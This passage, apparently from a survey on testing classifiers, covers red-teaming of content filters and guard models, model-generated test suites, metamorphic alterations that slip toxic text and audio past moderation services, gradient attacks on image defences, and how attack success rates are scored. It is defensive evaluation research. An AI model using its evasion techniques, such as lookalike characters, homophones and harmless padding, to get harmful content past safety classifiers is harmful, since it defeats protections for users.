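| Average time to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages blocked in ordinary data | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Retraining roughly doubled the time attackers needed, without harming ordinary performance. The ordinary test set had 100,033 passages, each labelled by at least two people, but there were only two misses, too few to show whether the miss rate had halved.

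To make the comparison fair in the main experiment with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every working day and did not reveal which one it was. Random assignment kept the best attackers from all working on the same classifier. Two other contractors checked each find, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then divided the total time spent, including time on failed attempts, by the number of successful finds.

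This result comes from specific attackers using specific tools. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the retrained classifier. In a sample of ten successful attacks on each classifier, the worst passage that fooled the original involved the loss of a hand, while the worst that fooled the retrained one only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked their own classifiers with the same tool, they found passages with more direct injuries because they used different strategies. The increase from 13 to 26 minutes is therefore good evidence that these contractors' methods worked less well against the retrained classifier. It is weaker evidence about a more inventive attacker, and 26 minutes would not deter someone with a strong motive.

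### Letting a language model propose the inputs

Ziegler and colleagues' tool suggested single words, whereas AdaTest, introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), uses a language model to write whole test cases for a person to select from. The user starts with a few examples on one topic, all of which the classifier may already get right. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, collects 25 to 150 new cases, runs them through the classifier, and sorts them by how badly the classifier does. The user reads only the top few, throws out any with the wrong expected answer, and keeps the rest. The kept cases go into the next prompt, so the proposals move towards valid, difficult inputs.

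One user tested how Microsoft's sentiment service handled negation, starting with "This is not good". The service gave this sentence no chance of being positive. A later suggestion, "I didn't think the pizza was any good", received a positive score of 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" received 0.94. The user only had to recognise that each sentence was negative.

Ten people with experience in machine learning tried AdaTest and CheckList, spending eight minutes on each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid cases and near-duplicates. They found many failures in topics where earlier CheckList templates had found almost none. For example, a template with a fixed verb tense would miss that the sentiment analysis service labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

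Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, to find acceptable political statements that Perspective would classify as toxic. Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they typed their own statements and watched the score change. Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. The tool's developers ran both studies, but the differences are large enough that some advantage would likely appear in other studies too.

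They also found that fixing one failure can create another. After they retrained a model that had labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. They found the new error in another AdaTest session and added examples of it to the training data. Testers therefore need to search for new failures after retraining, because rerunning the old cases may not reveal what the retraining broke.

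### Checking generated cases with a second model

AdaTest needs a person in every round. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) generated cases without a person, using a second model as a filter. They used GPT-3.5 to write cases for 24 of HateCheck's 29 functional tests, leaving out the five on spelling. The second model estimates whether a statement follows from a text. To check a case of negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die", a program uses this model to test whether the text contains a negation, then deletes the negating words and tests whether the remainder is hateful. The case must pass both checks. The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 cases overall.

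A doctoral student with expertise in the field then judged whether 951 of the generated cases matched their intended behaviour. Before filtering, 83.3% did, compared with 88.6% after. The filter was crude, because 133 of the 207 cases it removed were good ones. Losing good cases matters little when a model can write more, but the filter could also make a suite easier, because it rejected the most cases in tests of negation, complex sentence structure and harmless words that resemble slurs. These tests are also difficult for detectors.

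Jin and colleagues used the suite to test HateBERT, a hate speech detector. HateBERT did worse on the generated cases than on HateCheck's in 10 of the 13 hateful tests, with gaps of up to about 30 percentage points. The generated hate often contained no slurs or swearing. One case was a question about why women bother with education when they should be looking for a husband. HateCheck's cases were harder in seven of the 11 harmless tests. GPT-3.5 was especially poor at writing cases with reclaimed slurs. One of its cases for that test, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur, so classifying it correctly doesn't show that a detector can recognise a reclaimed one.

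*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines an attacking model, a critic model and human review to build RabakBench, which tests guard models on Singlish (an English-based creole spoken in Singapore), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The attacking model writes a message in Singlish, a guard model classifies it, and the critic checks for a misclassification. This loop repeats to collect both harmful messages that the guard model misses and harmless ones that it flags. A person then removes messages that make no sense or do not match local usage.

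The loop supplied 293 of the 1,341 Singlish messages, and the rest came from local web forums, some of them rewritten as requests to a chatbot. Three language models voted on the labels. Chua and colleagues chose these models from six candidates by comparing their labels for 50 messages with those of six trained Singlish speakers. They then used another language model to translate the messages, with language experts writing examples for it to follow and rating a sample of the results. These are the F1 scores for five of the 13 guard models and moderation services they tested:

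| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% |

The gaps between languages are the clearest result, because each column contains the same messages. WildGuard and the AWS service were useful in Singlish but caught almost nothing in Tamil. Individual scores are harder to interpret because 76.6% of the messages are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 87%, higher than the four-language average of any of the 13 classifiers. Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47% with the 86% its developers reported on English tests, but most of that difference comes from Malay and Tamil,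 and its Singlish score is only seven points below the English one.

The test also revealed false alarms. Singlish speakers may talk about jumping onto the train tracks to express frustration, and most of the guard models treated this as a serious risk of self-harm.

### Cost, variety and realism

These studies used different classifiers and measured effort in different ways, so their methods can't be ranked on a single scale. According to Kiela and colleagues, writing and checking an entry for the language inference task cost about $1.00 when the writer had to try to fool a model, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for ordinary datasets. They expect the cost to rise as models improve, because more attempts will fail. In later rounds of that task, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a confirmed error. AdaTest's five- to tenfold advantage is the best evidence that a language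 model reduces the human time needed for each valid failure. Full automation takes even less human time per case, but not necessarily per valid failure, because people still have to find the invalid cases.

People and language models both tend to repeat themselves. In the second round of Vidgen and colleagues' project, writers who had found a weakness kept entering the same sentence with a different group named, and the researchers had to ban the practice. The detector also did much worse in that round on entries by people whose writing was not in its training data, so the ten writers had recognisable habits. Kiela and colleagues got more varied sentences when writers edited a real product or service review than when they started from scratch.

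*BARRED* (2026) notes that a language model with a simple prompt tends to produce typical examples. Its method for generating guard-model training data lists the ways cases can differ and samples across each of them. This works for the differences that someone has thought to list. GPT-HateCheck's cases were more varied than HateCheck's by a measure of repeated phrases, but HateCheck used templates, which repeat phrases by design.

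The evidence that model-written cases are realistic is weaker. Jin and colleagues report that their generated cases were much more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, than HateCheck's were, and they take this as a sign that the cases are more natural. But text from one language model is often predictable to another, and real comments are full of slang and typing errors, which make them less predictable. *SEAHateCheck* has 19,802 model-written cases and 13,579 from templates. The model-written ones were about 50% longer because the model added qualifiers.

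*Fence* (2026), another method for making training data for guard models, is designed to make the examples realistic. One language model writes examples, and a second classifies each as real or synthetic and explains why. Those explanations go into the first model's next prompt. The second model does not check whether an example breaks the guard model's rules, so a realistic example can still have the wrong label.

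Tests of image classifiers face a similar problem, because a generated picture may change a classifier's decision by no longer showing what it should. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people checked generated pictures of handwritten digits that had changed a classifier's decision. They accepted only 11 of 25 (44%) as valid, and each valid picture took 42 random starting points. Keeping the generator closer to its typical output raised the share of valid pictures to 80%, but moving it closer still lowered the share to 68%. These samples were small.

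### Why label errors pile up among the failures

A search for failures also finds mistakes in the labels. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 cases and mislabels 5% of them, and the classifier gets 2% wrong. If these errors are independent and there are two classes, the classifier will disagree with the label in about 68 cases, but it will be wrong in only 19 of them. A tester who recorded every disagreement as a failure would include 49 correct decisions with wrong labels, nearly three quarters of the total. This share grows as the classifier improves, because real errors become rarer while the label errors remain.

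Wrong labels are common enough in practice to matter. Annotators disagreed with the label on about 7% of the filtered GPT-HateCheck cases they checked. Human writers make such mistakes too. In Ziegler and colleagues' first round, contractors were supposed to submit only passages that they believed described an injury, but labellers judged that just 46% of the 1,492 passages used for training did.

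More realistic cases can be harder to label. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, when writers based their entries on real posts and wrote more implicit hate. Some of those disagreements were about whether an entry was realistic or what type of hate it contained. The researchers sent nearly 1,000 entries in each of those two rounds to experts to settle disagreements.

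### What people still have to decide

A second model can catch careless labeling errors, but it can't settle what the label should mean. One GPT-HateCheck case states that all heterosexuals should be eradicated, and it is labeled harmless because it was written as abuse of an unprotected group. HateCheck's definition includes sexual orientation as a protected characteristic, which suggests the opposite label. Vidgen and colleagues, however, explicitly left heterosexuals out of their definition. Whoever is responsible for the classifier has to choose a rule before anyone can say whether the classifier failed.

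It also matters who checks the cases. When Jin and colleagues asked crowd workers whether cases matched their intended behaviour, agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.05. Checking that a sentence is hateful is much easier than checking that it expresses hate in one particular way, and the second task may need people who have studied the suite. In the AdaTest study, participants also wrote statements on behalf of the political side they opposed, and checkers from that side accepted these as something they might post only half as often as statements by their own side. A tester who wants to know whether a classifier silences a group therefore needs members of that group to write or check the cases.

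People also decide where to search. The emoji failures appeared when researchers told writers to use emoji, after four rounds in which the detector had seemed to be improving. People must choose which classifiers to attack too, since cases collected against one classifier may be unfairly hard for that classifier. An algorithm can do the rewording instead of people, but it needs a rule for which changes keep the correct label the same.

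## How do algorithms search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong?

A program can try thousands of inputs in the time a person takes to write one, but it can't be sure of the correct label for an input it has just made. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by applying changes that people have already judged not to affect the label. Worst-case search allows only changes too small to affect the label. Slice discovery looks for groups of errors in data that people have already labelled, so it doesn't make new inputs.

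### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when the correct output of a program is hard to work out. They may not know what the program should return for a given input, but they often know how its outputs for two related inputs should compare. They call this expectation a metamorphic relation. For a classifier *f* and a label-preserving change *T*, the relation is usually

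*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

CheckList's invariance tests check this relation, and a program reports a failure whenever the two decisions differ.

The results depend heavily on which changes the tester chooses. For *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study of text moderation, annotators read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese collections of abuse and spam. They judged that 1,476 were toxic and that 121 of those had been altered to get past a moderation system. The researchers derived eleven relations from these alterations. Six alter characters, for instance by swapping one for a lookalike; four alter words, for instance by swapping one for another that sounds the same; and one surrounds the toxic sentence with harmless text.

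The researchers tested services from Google (Perspective), Baidu and Huawei, along with two academic models. They first ran the unaltered messages through each system and kept only those that it flagged, so that they could blame the alteration for any later miss. They then altered the kept messages and calculated

error finding rate = misclassified cases / all generated cases

These are some of the results for the commercial services. The last column gives the range across the alterations, leaving out one relation that no system failed.

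| Service and content | Unaltered messages flagged | Error finding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | 1,306 of 1,633 (80%) | 19.4–83.9% |
| Baidu, abuse | 985 of 1,515 (65%) | 0–38.0% |
| Baidu, spam | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0–52.2% |
| Huawei, abuse | 598 of 1,515 (39%) | 0–77.4% |
| Huawei, spam | 288 of 1,000 (29%) | 0–82.5% |

The rates of zero probably come from simple rules that strip out unusual symbols and spaces before the classifier sees the text. The middle column matters as much as the last one, because the error finding rate ignores messages that the service missed in their original form. Baidu's spam filter has a lower error finding rate than Google's abuse filter, but it flagged only 28% of the spam to begin with. Assuming that the messages each filter missed at first stayed missed, both would catch about 13% of the messages the researchers started with under the alteration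 that was most effective against each.

A metamorphic test also depends on *T* preserving the label. Two annotators rated 100 altered sentences for each relation on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average agreement that the text was toxic was 4.51 across all relations combined. One of the relations with the highest error rates shortens an English word to its initial. This may leave a reader unsure what the word was, and in such cases a "miss" could be a reasonable decision.

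When the researchers added 300 failing cases to the training data of their own abuse detector, its error finding rates fell from between 12% and 81% to at most 5.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed (from 91.5% to 91.2%). But the new test cases used the same kinds of alteration as the new training cases, so the result shows that the detector learned those alterations, not how it would handle one that nobody had listed.

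The same lead author later applied the method to speech in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Twenty annotators checked 2,000 altered clips from video and messaging platforms, and the researchers derived 14 relations. Five change a basic property of the sound, such as its speed or volume, seven combine such changes into effects like echo, and two change how a speaker says the words. The researchers converted toxic text to speech, starting with 100 clips per kind of content, and again, for each system, kept only the clips it caught.

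The error finding rate, averaged over the changes, was 38.6% for Gladia and 18.3% for Assembly AI in English, and 35.1% for Baidu, 16.7% for Nextdata and 51.1% for Tencent in Chinese. Rates for individual changes ranged from 0% to 100%, so the averages depend on which changes were included. Some rates also come from few clips, since Tencent's service caught only 33 of the 100 original spam clips. Here too, a change that distorts speech enough to confuse a classifier may confuse a listener. Annotators rated the altered clips 4.29 out of 5 for recognisability, averaged over all the changes.

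Retraining an open model from Roblox, the gaming company, on altered clips made it much more reliable. For one effect, the model still missed 40% of insults, although the researchers describe the remaining error rate as nearly zero. It also began to flag some harmless clips, and the false alarm rate reached 10% for one of the changes. A tester who altered only toxic clips would not have noticed these false alarms.

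### Searching for the worst permitted change

Metamorphic testing tries a fixed list of changes and ignores how close each one came to altering the decision. A worst-case search uses that information to choose its next attempt. Let *x* be an input with correct label *y*, and let *N*(*x*) be the set of permitted versions of it. For images, *N*(*x*) often contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount *ε*. The search tries to solve

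maximise *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) over all *x′* in *N*(*x*)

where the loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct class. If *ε* is small enough, the correct label is the same everywhere in *N*(*x*), and nobody has to check the resulting image.

The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program takes a step of size *η* in that direction, and if the step leaves the permitted set, a projection *P* moves it back to the nearest permitted point:

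*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + *η*∇*L*(*x*ₖ))

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses *a* and *b*, and a classifier computes *s* = *a* + 2*b* − 1 and answers "cat" if *s* is positive. The original image is (0.50, 0.35), a cat, and each pixel may change by up to 0.10. With *L* = −*s*, the gradient is (−1, −2), so the search should darken both pixels, and the second one twice as fast. With *η* = 0.03, it runs as follows:

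| Step | After the gradient step | After projection | *s* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.35) | 0.20 | Cat |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.29) | (0.47, 0.29) | 0.05 | Cat |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.23) | (0.44, 0.25) | −0.06 | Not a cat |

The second step lowered *b* to 0.23, and the projection raised it to 0.25, the lowest permitted value. By then the image had already crossed the boundary.

In this example the gradient is the same everywhere and leads straight to the worst point. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so the search can stall before it reaches a failure. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the search finds no failure. Any failure the search finds is real, but the search can miss others, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. A weaker search misses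 more failures and makes the classifier look more robust.

Suppose the developer of the two-pixel classifier multiplies *s* by 1,000. The classifier still makes the same decisions, so it fails on the same inputs. But many searches use a loss called cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. For the original image, that probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. The search never leaves its starting point, and the tester wrongly records the classifier as robust.

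### What stronger searches did to published defences

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true risk and the risk that a given search measures the model's "obscurity" to that search. They rebuilt several published defences for image classifiers and attacked them again:

| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of search | Accuracy under a stronger search |
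|---|---|---|
| Adjusting images to look more typical | 75% | Under 10% |
| Removing noise with a neural network | 75% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding images at random | 36% | About 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Training on adversarial images | 47% | About 47% |

The noise-removing network had won a competition for defences against adversarial images. It had learned to clean up images made to fool the undefended classifier, and its original test used images of that kind. When Uesato and colleagues ran the gradient search on the network and classifier together, accuracy fell to zero. For defences where the gradient was missing or useless, they used a slow method that works without it. They nudged the image in random directions, measured how the score changed, and used those changes to estimate which direction to search in.

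In one test, a detector flagged an image as adversarial if a model of ordinary images assigned it a low probability. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial images from a search that didn't account for it. When the search also favored images with a high probability under the model, the detector caught none.

Training on adversarial images was the only defense that held up. On just 0.2% of images, the gradient-free search succeeded where the gradient search had failed. Agreement between two quite different searches is better evidence than either result alone, although both could miss the same failures.

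Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be wrong, partly because each team had tuned the attack it used to test its own defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which runs four searches with fixed settings. Two are gradient searches that reduce their step size when progress slows, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the classifier's scores are all multiplied by the same positive number. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients. An input counts as a failure if any of the four searches succeeds.

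Running four searches together on 49 published models whose decisions involve no randomness gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For one model, the search that used cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, almost as high as on unaltered images, while the four searches together lowered it to 40.2%.

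Some software testers instead look for inputs that activate as many of a network's units as possible, by analogy with measuring how much of a program's code a test runs. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, cite studies that found little connection between this coverage and robustness, and they return to using the loss. High coverage shows that the inputs were varied, but it is weak evidence about how many failures remain.

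### Where the robustness leaderboards stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, because developers could otherwise end up building defences against AutoAttack alone. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its 186 models in July 2026. These were the highest robust accuracies on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes:

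| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best accuracy of any ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 1.6%) | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Changes that a person would hardly notice still make these robust models misclassify many images they otherwise get right, and the models are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Some of that accuracy gap comes from comparing models with different designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of change. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what developers could achieve now.

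The leading model on both datasets uses MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations inside the network. In *MeanSparse* (2024), the method's developers attacked a smaller model with a search designed to get around it. Robust accuracy fell further than under the standard gradient search but stayed two to four points above that of the same model without MeanSparse. The gain therefore looks real but modest, at least against that attack.

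Tailored attacks take expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write them. In results from March 2025, one agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. As language models improve, testers may no longer have to choose between a standard search and a tailored one.

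Robust accuracy also applies only to the changes in *N*(*x*). One defence from 2019 kept 59.5% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test, where every pixel could change slightly. The same defence kept only 8.3% in *Mind the box* (2021), which limited the total change across the image, so the search could alter a few pixels a lot. An attacker can make the second kind of change, or ignore both limits, for example by taking a different photograph.

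### Finding slices where errors gather

Some failures can be found without altering any inputs, by grouping cases already in the test data. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied what happens when one label covers several kinds of case. One of their examples is a classifier for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without.

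The classifier did best on patients with a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so their doctors had already found the problem. About 80% of the positive cases had a drain, which kept the classifier's overall score high. The cases without a drain matter most for diagnosis, but they were the minority and the dataset did not identify them, so a radiologist had to go through the images and label them.

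Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find groups of images that a classifier often gets wrong. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them, which works only for subtypes they think of. They can also look for what the errors have in common, but may miss patterns that are hard to see. Or a program can cluster the images and compare error rates between clusters.

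Slice discovery methods develop the last idea. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an error slice by a shared attribute, such as the angle of an X-ray, for which

*e*(inputs of class *y* with the attribute) ≫ *e*(inputs of class *y* without it)

where *e* is the error rate. If the dataset records attributes, a program can simply try combinations of them. SliceTeller, one of the methods that *CASPER* (2026) reviews, does this with an algorithm for finding frequent patterns. The tester sets a minimum size for a pattern, since otherwise the program would return an enormous number of slices. That setting also hides any rare kind of input that falls below it.

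When the attributes are not recorded, the program has to find the groups itself. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The network is one that places images and text in the same space.
2. A statistical model groups inputs that have similar embeddings and also similar labels and predictions, so that a group tends to contain one kind of error.
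3. The program compares each group with a large collection of phrases and returns the closest one as a description, for example "a photo taken at night".

In tests on image, medical and time-series data, Domino found 36% of 1,235 planted error-prone slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. If such a tool finds no error-prone slices, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

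A reported slice can also arise by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong at random, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 inputs. About 16 of the groups will contain four or more errors by chance, an apparent error rate of at least 20%. The tester needs new examples that fit the slice's description to find out whether the classifier's error rate is really higher on them.

Recent work tries to explain slices as well as find them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a classifier that first predicts readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts. This separates slices where the classifier gets a concept wrong from slices where it gets every concept right but has rarely seen them together. The distinction helps a developer choose a fix, since the first problem may require better recognition of one feature and the second requires more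 examples of the combination. However, someone must supply the concepts and train the extra model.

It is less clear how well these methods work on messier data. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mostly contain simple misleading correlations, such as water birds that nearly always appear in front of water. It adds a benchmark for systems that locate several objects in one image, where an error may depend on how the objects are arranged.

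### Collecting hard inputs from the world

A program can also search a much larger pool than the test set. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, removed those that a standard classifier called ResNet-50 got right, and checked the rest by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. ResNet-50 scores close to zero on them because they were selected from its mistakes, but DenseNet-121, a different model that played no part in the selection, also got only about 2% right. The two models shared weaknesses, such as relying on colour, texture and background.

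Later models classified most of the images in ImageNet-A correctly. In 2022 Google's CoCa, a model trained on billions of images and their captions, reached about 90% accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels. A collection like this contains inputs that were hard for the classifiers of its time, so to keep it useful, testers have to repeat the search with the classifier they want to test.

### What each search can reach

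Researchers have seldom run these searches against the same classifier. In the audio study by Wang and colleagues, the gradient search produced errors on 90.5% of English clips, compared with 57.2% for the metamorphic relations, but it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services do not give. Two searches without that access produced errors on 35.0% and 10.5%. These figures probably understate what such searches can do, because Wang and colleagues limited them to ten rounds, while Croce and Hein allow the gradient-free search in AutoAttack 5,000 queries per image.

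Gradient search also suits images and sound better than text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Text searches must swap whole words or characters, and each swap may change the meaning. The text study by Wang and colleagues cites an earlier finding that 44% of cases from leading methods had altered meanings or broken grammar. Two such methods, which try many replacements for each sentence, caused errors in 65.0% and 47.8% of cases on the researchers' own detector. Individual metamorphic relations caused errors in 12% to 76% of cases on what appears to be the same detector, with one query per case. The relations' advantage was speed, since the other two methods took 73 and 605 times as long.

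All of these searches start from existing inputs, which can make some weaknesses hard to find. The detector from earlier, for example, misses every hateful comment phrased as a compliment. A metamorphic test that keeps only the comments the detector originally caught will discard all of these hateful compliments at the start. A worst-case search explores small changes to existing comments, and is unlikely to turn an insult into a hateful compliment one word at a time. Slice discovery could find the problem, but a test set of 10,000 comments would contain only about ten examples, fewer than many tools accept as a group. A tester who suspects the weakness can write 50 such comments in an afternoon and then use a program to vary them.

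## How are the results of a test suite scored?

Running a test suite produces one decision per case, and testers can compute several scores from those decisions. Each score measures a different aspect of the classifier's performance, so the ranking of classifiers may change with the score used.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a functional test, or pass rate | Correct cases / all cases in the test | How often does the classifier get this behaviour right? |
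| Failure rate | 1 − pass rate | How often does it get this behaviour wrong? |
| Attack success rate | Goals that attackers achieve / goals they attempt | How often does an attacker with these methods and this many tries succeed? |
| Accuracy under the worst permitted change, or robust accuracy | Inputs that stay correct throughout the search / all inputs | How many inputs resist every change that the search tries? |
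| Consistency | Pairs or sets with every answer correct / all pairs or sets | Can the classifier tell similar inputs with different labels apart? |
| Miss rate at a fixed false positive rate | Harmful cases missed / all harmful cases, at the threshold that flags, say, 1% of harmless inputs | How much gets through at a tolerable cost in false alarms? |

When misses are very rare, testers can instead measure how long an attacker takes to find one, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

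### What counts as one failure

A pass rate depends on what the tester counts as one case. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) treats a text and all its altered versions as a single invariance case, which the classifier passes only if its decision is the same for every version. If each alteration independently has a 5% chance of changing the decision, the classifier passes 95% of cases with one alteration per text but only about 60% with ten. Wang and colleagues' study of text moderation counted each altered message separately, which would give a pass rate of 95% with either one or ten alterations. The stricter count is better suited to testing against an attacker who can try all ten alterations, and the separate count to testing against accidents such as typos.

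Scores also depend on the cut-offs that turn a model's probabilities into labels. Two of the sentiment models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested had learned only the labels positive and negative, so the researchers counted a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Under that rule, BERT failed 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" and none of the sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives. A wider neutral band would have reduced the failures on neutral sentences and might have added some on the others.

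An attack success rate depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the usual figure is the share of attackers' goals that they achieve, not the share of attacks that succeed. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

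If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. A published comparison of two attacks on a language model gave one method 392 tries per goal and the other only one, so the reported success rates of 89% and 31% don't show which method is better. A classifier usually gives the same text the same decision every time, so tries against it have to be different rewordings, and their results are not independent. The success rate still rises with the number of tries, so testers should fix that number and report it.

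Somebody also has to judge each success, for example by deciding whether a reworded threat that got past a filter is still a threat. Suppose the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of failed attempts. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will on average be

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge's true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second. A tester who checks a sample from each system by hand can estimate *t* and *f* and then solve for the true rate *a*.

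Consistency is hard to interpret without accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, calculate the range of consistency possible at a given accuracy. A classifier that gets 150 of the 200 items in 100 pairs right must get both items right in at least 50 pairs and at most 75. If its errors fell at random, it would get both right in about 56 pairs on average. They define relative consistency as the probability that random errors would give a consistency no higher than the observed one. A classifier with 150 correct items and 55 fully correct pairs has a relative consistency of 37%, while one with 130 correct items and 45 fully correct pairs has 93%.

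Relative consistency helps explain the result for the grammatical parser, which got both sentences right in only 17.3% of the pairs that Gardner and colleagues wrote. If the parser had the same accuracy but made its errors at random, it would get both right in about 31% of pairs. Its relative consistency is close to zero. A parser that tended to choose the same reading for both sentences would produce this pattern, because that reading is correct for only one of them. The calculation assumes that all items are equally hard, which is rarely true.

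### Averaging over behaviours

HateCheck's functional tests each contain between 30 and 189 cases. An average over all cases therefore gives the test for positive statements about a group (189 cases) about six times the weight of the test for harmless words that resemble slurs (30 cases). The weights differ because a sentence with a slot for seven groups produces more cases than a sentence without one, not because the first test is more important.

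Luz de Araujo and Roth avoid this by taking the plain mean of the pass rates, so that each functional test counts equally. The result still depends on how finely the writers divided each behaviour. Five of HateCheck's 29 tests are about spelling, for instance, and only two are about counter-speech. These are four ways to summarise the results that Röttger and colleagues published:

| Summary | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
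|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case counts equally | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Every functional test counts equally | 63.5% | 61.4% | 76.9% | 36.6% |
| Hateful and harmless cases count equally | 55.8% | 57.0% | 68.9% | 47.8% |
| Worst functional test | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 0% |

On HateCheck, the BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets scores three points higher than the other BERT model when every case counts equally, because it flags more cases and most of the cases are hateful. It scores lower than the other model when the hateful cases as a group and the harmless cases as a group have equal weight.

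Judging a classifier by its worst functional test prevents strong results on other tests from hiding a complete failure. By that score, Perspective ranks below both BERT models because it flagged nearly every sentence of negated hate, although it did better than either model on most tests. The worst score is also sensitive to chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on each of 29 behaviours, and each behaviour is tested with 30 independent cases, its worst result will average about 78%.

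Publishing the full table, as Ribeiro et al. and Röttger et al. did, lets readers calculate whichever summary they need. But to choose a classifier from the table, a developer still needs somebody to decide how much each behaviour matters.

The same problem arises when testers combine a suite score with the score on an ordinary test set. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) uses the harmonic mean of the two scores so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. A classifier that scores 92% on held-out data and 10% on the suite gets 51% by the arithmetic mean but only 18% by the harmonic mean.

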